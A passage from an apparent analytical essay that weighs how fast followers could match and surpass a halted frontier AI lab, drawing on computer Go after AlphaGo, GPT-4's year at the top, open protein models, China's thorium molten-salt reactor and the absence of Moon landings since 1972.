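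China might also take the lead one skill at a time. ByteDance's Seedance is among the most capable video generators in the world, and 祁 thinks the company's huge platforms for making and sharing video give it an advantage that does not depend on following the leader. Gul expects that no single Chinese company may ever beat the American labs on every measure, but that many will each beat them on a different one. These separate leads would not amount to parity, though they could still matter commercially.

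The clampdown on distillation may eventually provide better evidence. It resembles one part of a halt because it removes part of what followers learn from the leader, though the leader keeps advancing. If it halved diffusion, a follower that started six months behind would, after a year, be about 9.3 months of the leader's progress behind with an own-research rate of 0.2, but only 7.1 months behind with a rate of 0.8. Analysts could tell these cases apart if they ran the same private tests throughout, but they would have to allow for changes in each side's compute and for the speed-up at Anthropic, either of which could easily produce a two-month difference.

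## Fields in which the leader stopped

No leading AI lab has halted, so nobody has seen a follower catch up with a halted leader and try to advance further. Leaders have stopped in a few other fields, though, and for a year the leader in language models seemed to have stopped. Computer Go is the most useful case because the followers published their results and could measure them precisely.

### Computer Go after AlphaGo

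In May 2017 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie. On 27 May Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that the program would play no more matches and that its research team would turn to other problems. They released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, promised one last paper, and hoped that other developers would "pick up the baton".

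DeepMind kept improving its Go programs after it stopped competing in May 2017. In October, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) presented a version that had learned entirely by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 40 days, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie. In December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that a more general program, AlphaZero, had beaten the three-day version by 60 games to 40. DeepMind's strongest Go program was probably the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero, so October 2017 is a better date for the halt than May.

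DeepMind published its method but not the code or the trained networks. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses it to look ahead. The network is then trained to predict the move the search rated best and the winner of the game, which improves the next search. Other programmers could write such a program, but training it took enormous compute. The volunteers behind Leela Zero, an open-source version, estimated that repeating DeepMind's training would take 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so they spread the work over many people's computers.

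The Chinese company Tencent may have been the first to catch up with AlphaGo. The International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones* reports that Tencent's program Fine Art beat Ke Jie on 17 January 2018 after giving him a two-stone head start. Fine Art had won 30 of its 34 recent games against professionals with the same handicap. It may therefore have been about as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had retired eight months earlier, but the two programs never played each other.

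Facebook's attempt is better documented. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) describes how its researchers began early in 2018 and released a program, with its code and trained network, on 2 May. The program had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and 198 of 200 against Leela Zero. Nine months later, *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presented a stronger version, trained on 2,000 graphics chips (GPUs). DeepMind's papers had left several important settings unclear, so the team had to choose its own and test them.

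Tian and colleagues called the result "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks, where a block is a small group of layers. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days had 40 blocks. Facebook therefore took between six and 16 months after the halt to match DeepMind's smaller programs, and didn't claim to have matched the largest.

### KataGo's cheaper match and later advance

The follower that went furthest in public was David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street and had far fewer chips than Facebook. In June 2019 his program, KataGo, surpassed Facebook's final network after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that this training took 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of the 74 GPU-years used for Facebook's program.

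The saving came from many modest improvements. Wu removed six of them, one at a time, in training runs of about two days. Each had cut training time by a factor of 1.25 to 1.65, and together they would account for a factor of about nine. Wu thinks that this understates their effect and that differences in engineering explain some of the remaining saving.

One improvement in KataGo was to have the network predict which player would control each point on the board at the end. Final ownership shows where a losing network went wrong, which the result of the game alone does not. Another improvement was to search quickly on three-quarters of the moves and carefully on the rest, and to train the network's choice of moves only on the careful searches. KataGo could then finish many more games with the same compute. Some of these ideas were not new, as other researchers had already tried predicting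 ownership when training networks on human games.

By the definitions used for AI models, KataGo in June 2019 had reached parity with much less computation but had barely advanced. The advance came in its next training run, from December 2019 to June 2020. Go programmers measure strength in Elo points, on a scale where a 400-point lead should mean ten wins for every loss. KataGo's history of its training runs lists the June 2019 network at 908 points. A year later, a network of the same depth had 1,645, and the strongest network, which was twice as deep, had 1,919. By the Elo formula, the 737-point gain at equal depth means more than 50 wins for every loss, though the project warns that the formula is unreliable for such large gaps.

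That advance took much more computation than the match had. The new run lasted 157 days, though it passed the old network within the first 14. Based on the project's reported GPU counts, it used about 6,700 GPU-days, 13 times as much as the June 2019 run, and 94% of that came after it passed the old level. By late 2022 KataGo's networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). This is about 41 GPU-years, still less than Facebook had used to catch up. A follower that learns to reach parity with less computation can therefore use what it saves to go further.

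Nobody can say exactly when KataGo passed DeepMind's best Go program, because DeepMind never released it. In September 2020, a forum user, wineandgolover, asked about this in *Bot strength*. Someone replied that KataGo was very likely already stronger on equal hardware, partly because its network receives extra information about the position. Others had compared the programs' choices in recorded games. If they were right, KataGo, an open program, took a little under three years to match what DeepMind had achieved in Go.

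KataGo's rate of progress relative to DeepMind's is also hard to measure. On DeepMind's own scale, its programs gained nearly 1,500 points in the 19 months between the match against Lee Sedol and the publication of AlphaGo Zero, or about 78 a month. KataGo gained about 61 a month at equal depth in the year to June 2020. The ratio is 0.8, but this is not a reliable own-research rate, because the two scales come from different opponents and conditions, and part of KataGo's gain was probably still below DeepMind's best level. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that progress collapses once the leader has gone.

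The followers also used one another's work. Leela Zero trained on some games generated by Facebook's networks, and its later networks became much stronger than Facebook's. KataGo's developers measured it against both. KataGo has been a volunteer project since November 2020, with 1,520 contributors and over 106 million training games, and it was still improving in the autumn of 2026, according to the KataGo training site. It switched to Transformers that August. By then Go researchers had no leader in their own field, but they could borrow from language-model research, which was much larger and still advancing.

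### GPT-4's year at the top

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A month later, Sam Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be "for some time", Gizmodo reported. For almost a year, no rival released anything as good. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, Willison (2024) recalled that until February 2024 nearly everyone who took the subject seriously considered GPT-4 the most capable model for most tasks.

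OpenAI had not halted. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quotes Altman telling the same audience that the company was "doing other things on top of GPT-4". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that OpenAI had also kept GPT-4 to itself for six months after training it. Rivals that matched the model a year after its release therefore did so about 18 months after OpenAI first used it.

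In the four weeks before 8 March 2024, four companies released models at or near GPT-4's level: Google's Gemini 1.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5. Inflection said that its model approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute, which is a typical reduction for a follower.

In late March, Claude 3 Opus narrowly took first place from GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo scores, and Claude scored 1,253 to GPT-4's 1,251, according to MSPoweruser's *Claude 3 Opus beats OpenAI's GPT-4 in important chatbot ranking*. At that difference, voters would prefer Claude's answer 50.3% of the time. Willison (2024), in *The king is dead*, welcomed the change but noted that it had taken a year for anyone to catch up. The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of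 Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that a new version of GPT-4 was back in first place by 12 April.

The leading labs' models remained close in performance into the summer. In June, *Anthropic and Google's new mid-sized models are on par with GPT-4o* (Lee, 2024) reported that the leading labs were delivering large price cuts but only small performance gains. OpenAI, the old leader, made the next clear advance in September with its first reasoning model, 18 months after GPT-4's release.

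This pattern fits the idea that matching a known level is easier than passing it, but it has other explanations. After the success of ChatGPT, several companies may have started large projects at about the same time and finished them at about the same time. A company also has a commercial reason to announce a model once it can claim to equal the best one, so releases would cluster at the leader's level even if the labs' research did not. OpenAI's own public models improved only slightly in early 2024. Going beyond GPT-4 was apparently difficult for everyone, including OpenAI, so the episode gives little reason to think that followers were worse at it than the leader.

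### Open protein models

Open work on proteins continued after the seven-month reproduction of AlphaFold 2. Other groups later rebuilt AlphaFold 2 more fully, and then its successor, AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. Some of them went on to predict how strongly a potential drug would bind to a protein.

That last step is an advance in one skill. A model that predicts binding strength can be more useful to a drug company than AlphaFold 3 without predicting structures any better, but parity with DeepMind's model would mean matching its accuracy on structures. DeepMind also never stopped, since it built AlphaFold 3 while others were rebuilding AlphaFold 2. The open groups did show that followers can choose a different goal from the leader's and get ahead on it while they are still catching up on the main one.

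### Molten-salt reactors

In the 1960s, engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran an experimental nuclear reactor whose fuel was dissolved in molten salt. The United States shut it down in 1969 and did not build a successor. A team at the Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics later developed its own reactor from the declassified American research, according to NEI Magazine.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences started the programme in 2011. Construction began in September 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel*, though an article in China Daily gives 2020. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 11 October 2023 and reached full operation in June 2024, as Power Magazine reports. China had matched the United States only in having built a working reactor of the same kind. The Chinese reactor produces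 2 megawatts of heat, and the American one had run at several times that power.

The advance came four months later, in October 2024, when the Chinese team added thorium to the salt, which nobody had done in a molten-salt reactor before. A thorium atom that absorbs a neutron turns into protactinium and then into a form of uranium that can serve as fuel. Wu and Li report in *China becomes first to transmute thorium into uranium for nuclear fission* that the team confirmed the conversion by measuring the protactinium. The team also refuelled the reactor without shutting it down, another first according to NEI Magazine.

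Four months is a misleading measure of how hard this was, because the Chinese had designed the reactor for thorium from the start and did much of the work of advancing during the 13 years it took them to catch up. Physicists had also understood the reaction for decades. Oak Ridge had hoped to use thorium in later reactors, so the Chinese team was carrying out a step the leader had already planned, as an AI follower might do with a halted lab's unfinished projects. The team's next step will take longer. The institute aims to have a 100-megawatt prototype running by 2035, 11 years after the small reactor reached full power.

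The team was large and well funded. Nearly 100 research institutes, universities and companies took part, and Chinese suppliers made over 90% of the components. Between 1969 and 2011, the field had lacked a government willing to pay for such a reactor. China had a reason to want one, because it relies heavily on imported uranium and has plenty of thorium.

### Crewed Moon landings

Crewed Moon landings are an extreme example of the importance of motive. American astronauts last landed in December 1972, and nobody has landed since. Other countries knew that a landing was possible and had extensive public records of how NASA had done it, and the United States had more of the know-how than anyone.

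Once the United States had won the race to the Moon, a landing by another country would have brought much less prestige at a similar cost, so the lack of one doesn't show that the task is too hard for a follower. A follower that fails to match or pass a leader may not have tried very hard, in which case the delay isn't evidence of weak research ability. In AI, followers will probably keep trying, because the best model attracts customers and governments regard the technology as a matter of security. But their motives could change. A Chinese lab that had matched the halted American models might prefer to sell its own cheaply, or put them into factories, rather than pay for research without a leader to follow.

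### The cases side by side

The protein models are missing from the table because DeepMind did not stop.

| Case | When the leader stopped | Time to parity | Time to a clear advance | What the leader left behind | Followers' resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Go | October 2017, after ending matches in May | 6 to 16 months for the 20-block programs; perhaps just under 3 years for the strongest | At most 32 months for the 20-block programs; unknown for the strongest | Published method and sample games, but no code or networks | Facebook: 2,000 GPUs. KataGo: under 30, then 46, then volunteers' machines |
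| Language models | March 2023, in appearance only | 12 months from release, 18 from training | Only small gains by rivals before OpenAI's own advance at 18 months | A model that anyone could use, with few technical details | Several well-funded companies |
| Molten-salt reactors | 1969 | About 54 years, or 13 from the start of China's programme | Another 4 months | Declassified research | A state programme with nearly 100 institutions |
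| Crewed Moon landings | December 1972 | No landing since | None | Extensive public records | Enough in several countries, but little motive |

In both cases where followers clearly passed a leader that had stopped, they could build on its published research. The time they took ranged from a few years to more than half a century and depended more on when someone decided to fund the work than on its difficulty, so averaging the rows would be meaningless. Only the Go row gives much evidence of the speed of a follower that kept trying throughout.

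### Why Go may flatter followers

A follower can measure progress unusually clearly in Go. KataGo could test each new network in 200 games against the current one, and it adopted the new network if it won at least half. Wu could therefore judge his progress without help from DeepMind. A language-model lab has no equivalent test of general capability, and OpenAI's trouble with Orion showed how a frontier lab can misread its own measurements. KataGo also made its own training data by playing, while a language-model developer has to find or create problems worth learning from.

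Experiments in Go also took few resources. Wu could measure the effect of a single improvement in two days, so KataGo's developers could tolerate being wrong much more often than a lab that has to test its ideas at frontier scale.

The leader's openness also helped. After it stopped competing, DeepMind explained its best method and said it wanted others to use it. A halted AI lab might publish nothing, especially if it halted because it thought the next step was dangerous. Four companies reached GPT-4's level within a year without a published recipe, so secrecy would not prevent parity. But a follower that had to guess the recipe may understand it less well and find it harder to improve.

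Finally, other fields kept supplying Go and nuclear engineering with new tools. KataGo took its latest network design from language models, and the Chinese reactor team had the benefit of half a century of improvements in computers and materials. If the leading AI labs halted, developers trying to catch up would have no larger, more advanced field of AI to borrow from, although universities and chip designers would continue their work.

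### Why the cases may also understate them

Some of the differences favour an AI follower. KataGo began as largely one person's project and has never had anything like the staff or income of Moonshot AI or Alibaba. Revenue from a better language model can fund its successor, which the model can also help write, whereas a better Go program earns its maker very little and can't help write the next one.

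The Go case also started from a level far above any human player, so most users of these programs had little practical need for a stronger one. Facebook had the most chips of the open projects but aimed only to reproduce DeepMind's result. If it had used its 2,000 GPUs to run Wu's methods, the advance would probably have come sooner.

Hindsight also affects the comparison, because people remember KataGo and not the projects it overtook. Tian and colleagues list several other open projects that had tried to reproduce DeepMind's results by 2019, including PhoenixGo, AQ and MiniGo, all at about Leela Zero's level. By June 2020, KataGo was well ahead of them. Using KataGo to predict what would follow a halt is still reasonable, because a halted leader has to worry about its best follower, not the average one. With half a dozen Chinese labs trying different approaches, one might do much better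 than a forecast for a typical lab would suggest.

Choosing which fields to examine is a more serious problem. China's reactor is in the news because it worked. When a leader abandons a technology and nobody takes it further, there is no catching up to report, and few people think of it as a race. The Moon landings are an exception only because the original achievement was so famous. A fair sample would start from a list of leaders that stopped, drawn up without knowing what happened next, and would probably include many more fields in which the followers gave up or never started.
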